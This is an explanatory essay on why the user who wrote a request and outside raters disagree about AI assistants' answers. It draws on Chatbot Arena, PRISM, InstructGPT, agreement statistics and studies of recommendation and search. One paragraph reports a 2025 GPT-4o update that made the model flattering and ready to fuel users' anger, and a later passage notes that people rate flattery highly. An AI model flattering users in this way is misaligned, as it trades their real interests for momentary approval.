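# How much people differ over AI answers to personal, creative and advice-seeking requests

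## How AI answers are rated, and what it means for a user and an outsider to disagree

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer requests written in ordinary language, and most requests have more than one acceptable answer. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer, and use these ratings to train and rank the assistants. Often the person who rates an answer is not the person who asked for it. This makes little difference when the request is for a date or a sum. But someone who wants advice, a story or help with a private matter may well prefer a different answer than the rater does, and researchers have to measure how often this happens and why.

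Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write to her sister, whom she has not spoken to for three years. She gets two drafts. One is long and warm. It apologises for the silence, tells the sister how much she has missed her and proposes a visit. The other is three sentences long, does not apologise and says that no reply is necessary. A stranger who reads the request and both drafts picks the warm one because it is kinder and more complete. The woman picks the short one. They disagree even though both drafts are competent and neither person has misread anything.

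Her choice could have several explanations. She may want only to pass on the news that their mother is ill, not to make up. That is her *goal*, what a user wants the answer for on this occasion, whether or not the request states it. Perhaps her last long letter started the quarrel. That is part of her *background*, the lasting facts about a user (knowledge, circumstances, health, culture) that change which answer serves them. She may simply like short messages. A lasting preference that her goal and background don't explain is *taste*. Or she might have chosen the warm draft if someone had asked her on Sunday. Change in one person's judgments from one conversation or day to the next is *occasion variation*, which can't be detected from a single rating.

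The two drafts are the *candidate answers*, the AI responses to one request that a rater scores or chooses among. The woman's verdict is the *user's own rating*. The stranger is an *outsider*, a rater who did not write the request and, unless told more, sees only the text of the conversation. The *self-outsider gap* is the difference between her rating and the stranger's rating of the same answers.

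### How people rate answers, and why outsiders do much of it

Raters either choose between answers or score each one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this format because they found it difficult to hold so many visitors to one grading standard. In PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people, each rater scores an answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stores a number from 1 to 100 that the rater never sees. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, point out that scores carry more information, because a researcher can turn them into a ranking but cannot turn a ranking back into scores. They acknowledge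 that the slider takes more effort, adds noise, and makes one person's numbers harder to compare with another's. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method between the two, in which a rater marks how much better one answer is than the other on a five-point or eight-point scale. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater cannot choose a tie.

How answers are shown to raters affects which one they prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, one at a time in one round and two at a time in another. The orders from the two rounds did not match in 58% of 500 comparisons. Raters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024,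 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A user's score from one year and an outsider's score from the next could therefore differ even if both people want exactly the same thing, so their choices between answers are a safer basis for comparing them.

Developers can't simply rely on users to rate answers, mostly because few users do. In *UXBench* (2026), a sample of 40,000 chat sessions contained 65 explicit dislikes. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks, about 200 of some 36,000 turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user's rating also covers only the answer that user received, while training requires ratings of several answers to the same request, sometimes from models that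 did not exist when the user made it.

Hired raters stand in for the users who wrote the requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers at a time, many of them to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had instructions to infer what the customer intended and to skip a request if the task was very unclear. The paper acknowledges that these labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so they could misread what a user meant.

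Relying only on users' ratings also has risks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included, among other changes, an added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering and readier to validate doubts and fuel anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and the changes together had probably weakened the main signal limiting flattery. A user's rating is good evidence of what the user liked at that moment, but it does not show whether the answer helped them. Disagreement with the user therefore does not by itself show that an outsider is wrong.

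### Outsiders against each other, and outsiders against the user

Disagreement can mean how much outsiders disagree among themselves or how much they disagree with the user, and it is easy to use one as a measure of the other. Researchers can express both as an *agreement rate*, the share of comparisons in which two raters prefer the same answer.

Outsiders can agree with each other and still disagree with the user. Suppose a share p of outsiders prefer the warm draft, while the woman who has to send the message prefers the short one. Two outsiders picked at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)², and she agrees with a random outsider with probability 1−p. If p is 0.95, outsiders agree with each other about 90% of the time and with her 5% of the time. If p is 0.5, both rates are 50%. A divided panel therefore guarantees that some outsiders disagree with the user, half of them if the split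 is even, but a united panel may agree or disagree with her.

The gap between a user's judgments and an outsider's needs a baseline, which is how often two outsiders agree with each other. If users judged answers to their own requests just as another member of the panel would, they would agree with outsiders at that same rate. Any effect of their unstated goals or private background would lower agreement below it. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Both figures are baselines for agreement between outsiders, and neither includes ratings from the users who wrote the requests.

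Chance matches also inflate agreement rates, especially when one answer is the popular pick. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each side. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If both raters choose the first answer half the time, C is 0.5 and an agreement rate of 0.70 gives a kappa of 0.40. If both choose the first answer 80% of the time, C is 0.68 and the same agreement rate gives a kappa of about 0.06. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise researchers to report such scores instead of percentages. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss's kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when each rater sees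 only some of the items.

A high kappa can partly reflect which ratings the researchers discarded. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five outsiders compare answers to real users' requests, and report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise wide disagreements more than narrow ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three ratings per item that agreed best and dropped any item on which even those three differed widely, partly because they considered such items "overly subjective". In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar filtering. This filtering makes sense for training a model, but it may well remove the very requests on which a user and an outsider disagree, so 0.89 is a poor guide to how far people would agree on the letter to the sister.

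### Why raw disagreement overstates real difference

People misclick, skim, get tired, and pick at random when two answers are close. Raters disagree partly for these reasons and partly because they want different things. Kraus and Kroll call the first part noise and the second signal. Xu and Jurgens (2026) similarly distinguish random from systematic variation in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement. When raters choose between two answers, a simple model separates noise from signal.

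Assume that each rater has a settled preference between the two answers and reports it with probability q, and the opposite with probability 1−q. Two raters with the same preference agree when both report it correctly or when both slip, so they agree at the rate

a = q² + (1−q)².

Two raters with opposite preferences agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 2q(1−q), and that equals 1−a. If a share d of all pairs of raters truly differ, the agreement rate that a researcher observes is

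A = (1−d)a + d(1−a),

and solving for d gives

d = (a − A) / (2a − 1).

If q = 0.9, then a = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so people who want the same thing still disagree 18% of the time. If the observed agreement is 0.70, the formula puts the share of pairs who want different things at (0.82 − 0.70) / 0.64, or about 0.19, rather than the 0.30 we would get from the raw figure. As a check, out of 100 pairs, about 81 share a preference and produce about 67 agreements, and the other 19 produce three or four by accident, for a total of 70.

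The answer depends heavily on q. All the values below are for an observed agreement of 0.70.

| Chance q that a rater reports the settled preference | Agreement a between raters who share a preference | Share d of pairs that truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | none needed |

We can test directly which row is realistic by having people judge the same answers twice. If a person's slips on the two occasions are unrelated, the rate at which they repeat a choice is exactly a. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes such a test with users' own ratings. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and three days later ten of them judged the same pairs again with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to q =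 0.8, the bottom row. At that value, 70% agreement between two different people would give no reason to think that they wanted different things.

The exact number is uncertain, because ten people and 75 comparisons leave a standard error of at least five points. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so some of the changes may be moves to indifference rather than reversals. Choices that people had first marked as "much better" held 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language-labelling tasks, a similar rate. These figures suggest that q = 0.9 overstates how reliable the raters are.

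The formula assumes that the two raters' errors are independent, but they may not be. If hurried raters all drift towards the longer answer, they agree for reasons unrelated to their settled preferences, and the formula then underestimates how much those preferences differ. It also assumes that q is the same for everybody. If a careful user and a careless outsider have reliabilities q₁ and q₂, the agreement rate for a shared preference becomes q₁q₂ + (1−q₁)(1−q₂), and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The quantity d is the share of pairs who differ, not the share of people who hold the minority preference, so if one person in ten prefers the short draft, d is 18%.

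*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also suggests that discussion can resolve a good part of initial disagreement. Researchers comparing summaries of the same text agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, where one came from a model and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes, and a summary is less personal than a family letter. Still, agreement without discussion ranged from 65 to 80% within the same kind of task, so it depends on how different the candidate answers are as well as on the topic and the people.

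Noise limits prediction in the same way. Researchers often study preferences by training a model to predict them. A *pooled model* is trained on everyone's ratings together, with no information about the individual, and *held-out accuracy* is how often a predictor orders answers correctly in conversations it was not trained on. Even a predictor that always gave each rater's settled preference would match only a share q of the recorded choices, so at q = 0.8 the maximum accuracy is 80%. More elaborate methods estimate the noise for each rater. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) fits a separate error rate for each person who labels the emotion in a text, because raw disagreement overstates how ambiguous the texts are. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes "disagreement deconvolution", an approach by Gordon and colleagues that estimates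 each rater's stable opinion and scores predictions against it.

### What three collections of ratings can show

PRISM comes closest to the case of the woman with the letter, because its raters judge answers to requests they wrote themselves. Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening request, and the participant scored each answer. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn, which the participant also scored. Because each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, researchers can see how one person scores answers across several conversations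 and how groups differ in the models they favour.

The study cannot separate differences between raters from differences between requests, because only one person rated the answers to each request. If a man in Chile gives low scores to advice about his job and a woman in Kenya gives high scores to advice about hers, the difference may lie in the people, the questions or the answers. The exchanges were also tamer than private use. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and because the participants wrote their requests for a paid study, some had nothing at stake in the reply.

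*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers. The researchers supplied some of the opening requests, and the annotators wrote the others and every later turn. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose among the same four answers, so we can see how people differ over the same request. However, the four answers are not typical of what an assistant would produce. Because independently generated answers tend to resemble each other, the researchers had a model write three answers together with instructions to make them diverse, then added one ordinary answer. For instance, some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" might want words about faith and others a secular reply, but they can't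 express that preference if all the answers are secular. Answers that contrast this sharply probably bring out more disagreement than everyday ones would, so the agreement rates are not those of an ordinary chat.

The annotators did not write the shared prompts, including the message about a loss. Each annotator picks the reply he or she prefers, whereas the InstructGPT contractors had to guess what a particular customer wanted. An even split among ten raters can therefore come from annotators who would want different things in the writer's position or from contractors who guess differently about one customer, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

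On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt votes once on the answers, and the site reveals the models' names only afterwards. By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. This is ample data for ranking models by prompt writers' choices but offers little information about any one writer, although researchers have used it to estimate individual taste. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The public log of 1.8 million votes that Chen and colleagues used omits the text of prompts and answers and identifies voters by network address, which only roughly corresponds to a person.

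As published, none of the three collections has both a prompt's author and outsiders rate the same answers, so none directly measures how much their ratings differ. In PRISM and Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. In Community Alignment, many people rate the answers to each shared prompt, but none of them wrote it. Annotators also wrote some prompts of their own, but these were meant to widen the range of topics rather than to collect second opinions.

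In a small check, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, took 160 votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without seeing the votes. Voter and student agreed 73 to 83% of the time, while two students agreed 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That explanation suits factual questions, and the students were told to check facts with a search engine, but for a letter to a sister it would assume, without showing it, that the outsider's judgment is more correct than the user's.

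The percentages also make agreement look stronger than it was, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons whoever judged them. If every verdict is treated as a choice between two answers, the published win rates imply that a voter and a student would have agreed 67 to 75% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore between roughly 0 and 0.4 for voter and student, and about 0.15 and 0.5 for the two pairs of students.

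*VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check on 100 votes about images, with three experts per vote. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. However, both checks combine all kinds of request and compare ordinary users with careful specialists, so the gap of about five points could reflect differences in expertise and effort as easily as anything the users knew about their own requests.

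## Three explanations of why outsiders judge differently

Suppose a man gives an AI assistant a poem and writes, "This is for my father's funeral. What do you think?" One answer calls the poem moving, picks out two lines that work well and corrects a misspelt name. The other goes through the poem verse by verse, marks the clichés and forced rhymes, and offers replacements. Most outsiders prefer the detailed critique, but he prefers the gentle answer.

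Researchers give three explanations of why outsiders judge an answer differently from the person who asked for it. The asker may know something about their situation that the outsiders don't (*missing context*). The asker may want something that other people in exactly the same situation would not want (*taste*). Or the asker and the outsiders may have much the same preferences, and the asker's choice on that occasion was partly chance. I will call this *shared preference*. All three can be true of the same set of ratings, so researchers disagree about how much of the gap each one accounts for.

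### Missing context

An outsider may have to guess why someone is asking. Suppose a man shares a poem he wrote for a funeral the next morning. He can't change it, because it is in the order of service, which has already gone to the printer. He wants to know whether he can read it aloud without embarrassing himself. The rhymes are plain because his father wrote plain rhymes for every family birthday, and the people in the church will recognise the style. If his message mentions none of this, an outsider will probably assume he wants to improve the poem, as most people who share a draft do.

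Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a model. A user starts with an intent and writes a prompt that expresses only part of it. The rater reads the prompt, works out which intents could lie behind it and, in the ideal case, prefers the answer with the highest average value across them. For a prompt x and an answer y, that value is

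u(x, y) = Σ p(i | x) · u(i, y),

where p(i | x) is the probability of intent i given the prompt, u(i, y) is what the answer is worth to someone with that intent, and the sum runs over all the possible intents.

Say an outsider thinks it 70% likely that the man wants to improve the poem and 30% likely that he wants reassurance before reading it. On a ten-point scale, she rates the critique 8 for improving the poem and 2 for reassurance, and the gentle answer 4 and 9. Weighted by those probabilities, the critique averages 6.2 and the gentle answer 5.5, so she picks the critique. The man knows he wants reassurance, so for him the gentle answer scores 9 and the critique 2. She has made no mistake, because the critique is the better choice for a typical person who sends that message. Other careful outsiders would reason as she did, so a panel can be nearly unanimous and still disagree with the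 user.

In this model, two people with the same intent value the answers alike, so an outsider who learns the user's intent should agree with the user. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances". They think that many, perhaps most, of the judgments raters make about AI answers are non-basic, because further information could reverse them. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

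Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, are more critical of outsiders' ratings. They call judging answers an "ill-posed task" when the request leaves out who is asking and why. For example, if someone asks "Is coffee good for you?", a reply about antioxidants and alertness may satisfy a healthy rater but be unacceptable to someone with hypertension. That question is about health facts, so if they are right, a subjective topic is not what makes people disagree. A related problem in training is that raters may use information that the model learning from them never receives, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls "hidden context".

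Context is hard to separate from taste. Malaviya and colleagues count the user's age, expertise and location as context, but also the length, format and tone the user wants. A request for a short summary can come from a goal, such as reading it before a train leaves in five minutes, or from a general taste for short summaries. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the "context" is a sentence naming the preferred answer. Prediction is then perfect, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer. Missing context is a testable explanation only if context means the user's goal and background. An outsider could then be told that the man reads his poem tomorrow, but not that he likes gentle answers.

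### Taste

The man's brother has also written a poem to read at the funeral, and it has gone to the same printer. The brothers' goals and backgrounds are about as similar as two people's can be, but this brother wants the critique, because he would rather know his poem's faults and is suspicious of praise. An outsider who learned everything about the funeral and the father still couldn't tell which brother would want which answer.

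Research on personalised reward models, which predict one person's ratings instead of an average person's, starts from this premise. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that can't tell people apart can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the system still wouldn't know who is asking.

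They also show how much we can gain by choosing afterwards. Let z be the probability that a particular person prefers the gentle answer, and let E mean the average over people. The best single choice for everyone succeeds at rate max(E z, 1 − E z). Choosing separately for each person succeeds at rate E max(z, 1 − z), which is never lower.

How much it helps to match answers to people depends on why the votes split. Suppose six writers in ten prefer the gentle answer, four prefer the critique, and each picks the one they prefer nine times in ten. The gentle answer then gets 58% of the votes, so giving it to everyone succeeds 58% of the time, while matching answers to people succeeds 90% of the time. Now suppose instead that all the writers are alike, and each picks the gentle answer 58% of the time, depending on mood. The votes split the same way, but knowing who is asking doesn't help. So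 an even split, including the 51 to 49 in the example, is not by itself evidence that people's tastes differ.

Barreto and colleagues represent a person's taste as a set of weights on features that matter to people in general. Suppose the gentle answer scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for frankness, and the critique scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the man gives warmth a weight of 2 and frankness a weight of 1, the gentle answer totals 2.0 and the critique 1.5. His brother's weights are the reverse, so for him the gentle answer totals 1.3 and the critique 2.1. The method learns the features from many people's choices, then estimates a newcomer's weights from only a few choices. It relies on choices because people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer to another. If that is right, even a thorough briefing from the user would leave something out.

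Taste is the part of a person's preferences that stays the same across prompts, though what they want can still vary from one request to the next. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, imagine a user who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. Their model of Arena votes lets preferences vary with both the person and the prompt.

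Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* against treating disagreement between raters as simple noise. They examined pairs of answers that had divided hired raters and attributed most of the disagreements to "individual predilections" rather than errors. Their categories separate disagreements caused by an underspecified task from those caused by aesthetic taste, as when raters choose between two competent recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". But they also class the technical level of an answer as style, and the right level depends largely on what the user already knows. Because they inferred the causes by reading the examples, they can't show that the same raters would make the same choices again.

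Barreto and colleagues concede that a pooled model is often better when people agree, because a personalised one may need more examples to do equally well. So their argument shows what personalisation could achieve if tastes differ a lot, but not whether they do.

### Shared preference

Everyone would agree on most pairs of answers to the man's request. If one answer were written as though the poem were a wedding toast, he, his brother and every outsider would reject it. Choosing between a gentle answer and a critique is harder when both are good, and something small can change the choice. He chose the gentle answer late in the evening, after hours on the phone with relatives. At breakfast he might have chosen the critique, as the outsiders did.

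A model trained on many people's pooled ratings can still treat requests differently. From enough ratings, it can learn that people who mention a funeral tend to want tenderness and people who are submitting to a magazine tend to want corrections. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PRISM-X*, and it implies that some apparent differences between people are really differences between their requests. When they brought PRISM participants back, training on each person's own ratings gave only a marginal gain over pooled training. They take this to suggest that "shared preference structure benefits most users".

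The individual differences that the pooled model misses may not be lasting either. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1990s that people often construct a preference when asked for one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies this idea to PRISM. The weight people gave to most features of an answer varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as between people. With that much variation, even real tastes would be hard to estimate from half a dozen conversations, and so hard to use in choosing an answer.

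Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* comes closest to stating this view in general terms. It reports on a continuing study in which members of the public talk to two unnamed models and compare them. It concludes that "people largely agree on what's better when they commit", and differ more in how they weigh things and how readily they name a winner. (Prolific uses "taste" for the ability to recognise a good answer, which everyone could have, so the word means almost the opposite of what it means here.) The evidence for agreement is indirect, because participants judged their own conversations and not each other's. Prolific infers agreement from its predictor, which could identify the winner about two times in three and barely improved when given information about the rater. The result would be the same if raters had lasting tastes that the predictor failed to detect.

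Few researchers hold this view in pure form, and none of those I have just named does. Prolific says that it is "not claiming it's noise" and has not yet run the retest that could show whether it is. Chen and colleagues do find stable differences between people. Kirk and colleagues think their personalised training captured some preferences that people can't put into words, and they suggest that the pooled model may have done well because participants returned to the same topics. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports no reliable gain from adding individual terms on real data, but notes that such a result can't show whether individual differences are absent or were just not found. The version worth testing is therefore that most of what anyone can predict about people's preferences is common to them, and that much of the rest either varies from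 one occasion to the next or is too faint to use.

### What each explanation predicts

Each column shows what we should see if that explanation accounted for most of the gap.

| Test | Missing context | Taste | Shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell outsiders the user's goal and background | They agree with the user much more often | Little change | Little change, because agreement is already near its limit |
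| Ask the same person twice | People repeat their choices while their goal stays the same | People repeat their choices | People agree with themselves hardly more than with others |
| Predict choices from past ones | Helps only where lasting background matters | Helps even on unrelated requests | Adds little to a pooled model |
| Compare request types | Largest gap where requests leave most out, including factual ones | Largest gap on style and creative work, even with detailed instructions | Similar gaps across types, after allowing for noise and close calls |

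A single row can't show which of the three explanations is right. Occasion variation is less likely if a person makes the same choice repeatedly, but the man with a deadline and the brother who distrusts praise would both repeat their choices. Past choices can also mislead. Someone with hypertension will keep choosing cautious health advice, which looks like a general taste for caution. To find out whether it is, we need to check whether that person also prefers cautious advice about other subjects, such as holidays.

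A changed choice can also reflect a new goal rather than unsteadiness. If the second session falls after the funeral, the man may want the critique because he now hopes to publish the poem. Retests are easier to interpret when they come soon enough for the goal to stay the same, but not so soon that people remember what they chose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a three-day interval to try to meet both conditions.

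Telling outsiders the context is the most direct test because it can separate two sources of error. Pitis and colleagues prove that a predictor's error is at most the sum of the error from guessing the context wrongly and the error from misjudging the answers given the right context. The same reasoning applies to a human outsider. Our outsider rates the gentle answer 0.7 points below the critique before she knows the purpose, and 7 points above it afterwards. If the man rates it 8 points above, they differ by 8.7 points at first, and knowing the purpose removes 7.7 of those. The remaining point could be taste or noise, and only a retest would show which.

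Even informed outsiders can't reach 100% agreement with the user in this test, because both outsiders and users make mistakes when judging. The test also has to compare outsiders' judgments with those of a real user. Outsiders who all receive the same invented backstory may agree with each other more simply because they now have the same instructions.

### Whether the user's own rating is the right standard

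We could know exactly why the man and the outsiders disagree and still not know whose rating should count. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* leaves this question open, stating that it does not claim OpenAI's researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences.

The user's judgment deserves weight because he knows what the answer is for and is the one who has to stand up in church. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that hired raters, by contrast, typically report how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, not what they would want as users. Users also notice things that others can't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says that it should be vegan. The researchers found that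 AI judges often failed to prefer a revision that fixed a user's complaint over one that didn't. This finding supports the point less than it seems to, because the judges were not people and the researchers had set aside personal complaints like the vegan one to concentrate on faults that would matter to anybody.

People sometimes choose what serves them badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would much rather have it out of sight. In their model, a person takes the next item whenever it appeals to their impulsive self, and their long-run self decides only when it doesn't. People can therefore consume more while getting less of what they want, and this can't be seen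 from their behaviour alone. The model is about social media, but flattery could work in the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave flattery higher ratings in the short term, and warn that it may harm them later. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same concern about assistants that satisfy immediate wishes at the expense of long-term well-being.

I think this objection is a good reason not to rely on the user's momentary choice, but it gives a stranger's preference no special authority. The host confuses what the guest does with what the guest wants, and could correct this by finding out what the guest would want on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this remedy is incomplete, because people's values can genuinely change and no version of them is simply the informed one. It proposes judging an assistant by the ideal of a good assistant,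 who respects the user's values and autonomy but also considers other people. Suppose one line of the poem would hurt the man's mother, who will be in the front row. The gentle answer doesn't mention the line, so he is pleased tonight but would hurt her tomorrow. An outsider might prefer the critique because it catches that line, and the man would probably accept that reason. He probably wouldn't accept it if the outsider just liked tighter rhymes.

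Users normally rate an answer before there is any result, so the argument that the user lives with the result also supports asking the man again after the funeral. If his two ratings differ, the later one isn't automatically better, since relief might make any advice look good. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, when people changed their minds about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They argue that a change should count if it comes from reflection but not from tiredness or inattention, though choices alone often don't reveal which it was.

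Even if the user has the final say, his single rating may not be the best evidence of what he wants. Suppose 90% of people have the same settled preference between two answers, and everyone reports their preference correctly 80% of the time. The user's rating then matches his own settled preference 80% of the time, while the majority choice of a large panel matches it 90% of the time. If preferences are split 55 to 45 instead, the panel matches his only 55% of the time. Adding more outsiders also won't help if the whole panel has misunderstood why he is asking.

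## How far outsiders' ratings depart from the user's own

We can directly measure how far outsiders' ratings depart from the user's own only when both judge the same material. Search-engine researchers have collected such judgments for decades. In the TREC evaluations, one person describes what they want to find and marks which documents are relevant, and other assessors then mark the same documents. The computer scientist Ellen Voorhees compared their choices by overlap, the number of documents both people marked as relevant divided by the number marked by at least one of them. The overlap was about 0.43 between two outsiders and between 0.4 and 0.5 for an outsider and the person who wrote the description, so outsiders disagreed with that person about as much as they did with each other.

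We would expect this when the goal is written down and taste hardly matters. In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) cite these figures and then test outsiders on a more personal question, how much another person would like a film.

### Guessing which films someone will like

Sixteen users each chose 15 films they had seen, scored them from 1 to 5 and wrote a sentence about each. Six recommendation methods, one of them random, then suggested further films, and the users scored those too. Nineteen outsiders estimated users' scores for the suggested films from their original 15 scores and reviews. Three outsiders usually judged each of the 284 pairs of user and film.

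| Comparison | Outsider and user agree | Two outsiders agree |
|---|---|---|
| Same score out of five | 33% | 38% |
| Same verdict on whether the user likes the film | 62% | 68% |
| Same order for two films, with a tie as a possible answer | 51% | 59% |

On each measure, outsiders agreed with the user five to eight percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. The two checks on Arena votes described earlier found gaps of a similar size, although they compared ordinary users with careful specialists.

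Lu and colleagues call the outsiders' accuracy moderate and find it encouraging, partly because 78% of the estimates came within one point of the user's score. But most scores on both sides were 3 or 4, so even pairing the published scores at random puts them within one point of each other about 66% of the time. For the simpler verdict of liking or not liking, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore about 0.24 between an outsider and the user, and about 0.35 between two outsiders.

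Combining three outsiders' verdicts raised agreement with the user only from 62% to 64%. If the three had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have reached about 68%, so they probably misjudged some of the same films. The outsiders did worst on films the user disliked.

The outsiders were much better at judging the recommendation methods. Their estimates ranked the six methods in an order close to that of the users' own scores, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.87 depending on the test (1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation). Mistakes about individual people partly cancel out in the average. A developer can therefore rely on outsiders to judge which of two systems is better, even if they would often choose the wrong film for a particular person.

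These outsiders also had far more to go on than a typical rater of AI answers, who knows nothing about the user's past choices.

### Conversations with a search service

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, studied a setting closer to the use of an AI assistant. Over 45 days, 51 people at a Chinese university took their own questions to a chat service. Human agents played the AI system and looked up answers in search engines. After each conversation, the user scored every turn and then the whole dialogue from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, scored transcripts while trying to put themselves in the user's place.

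The middle of the three outsiders' scores matched the user's score for the whole dialogue 33% of the time. Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and agreement rose to 62% when the researchers merged those two grades. Agreement on single turns was higher, at 39% before merging and 68% after.

The outsiders also disagreed with each other, so the researchers had them reconsider the disputed dialogues, first alone, then after seeing each other's scores, and finally in a meeting to discuss the remaining cases. With the top two grades merged, Fleiss's kappa among the outsiders rose from 0.12 to 0.99, which is almost complete agreement. Their agreement with the user, however, stayed between 62% and 66% throughout, including when a senior annotator decided the scores instead.

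Part of the mismatch comes from different standards, since one person's 3 may be another's 4. To allow for this, Chu and colleagues took pairs of dialogues that the same user had scored differently and checked whether the outsiders ranked them in the same order. Before any revision, the outsiders did so 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the three opinions. This is better agreement than the exact matches suggest, but the two conversations in each pair were different, and one might have gone badly wrong. Choosing between two competent answers to the same request is probably harder.

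The user and the outsiders differed by at least two points in 33 dialogues. (The published percentages fit a total of 159 dialogues, which would make these about a fifth.) The user gave the lower score in 29 of the 33. Eight of those users gave no reason. Of the other 21, eight thought the replies were too short to be useful and three thought they were too long. There were two complaints each about slow replies, one-sided replies and replies that missed the question, and one each about an aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organisation and the lack of a clarifying question.

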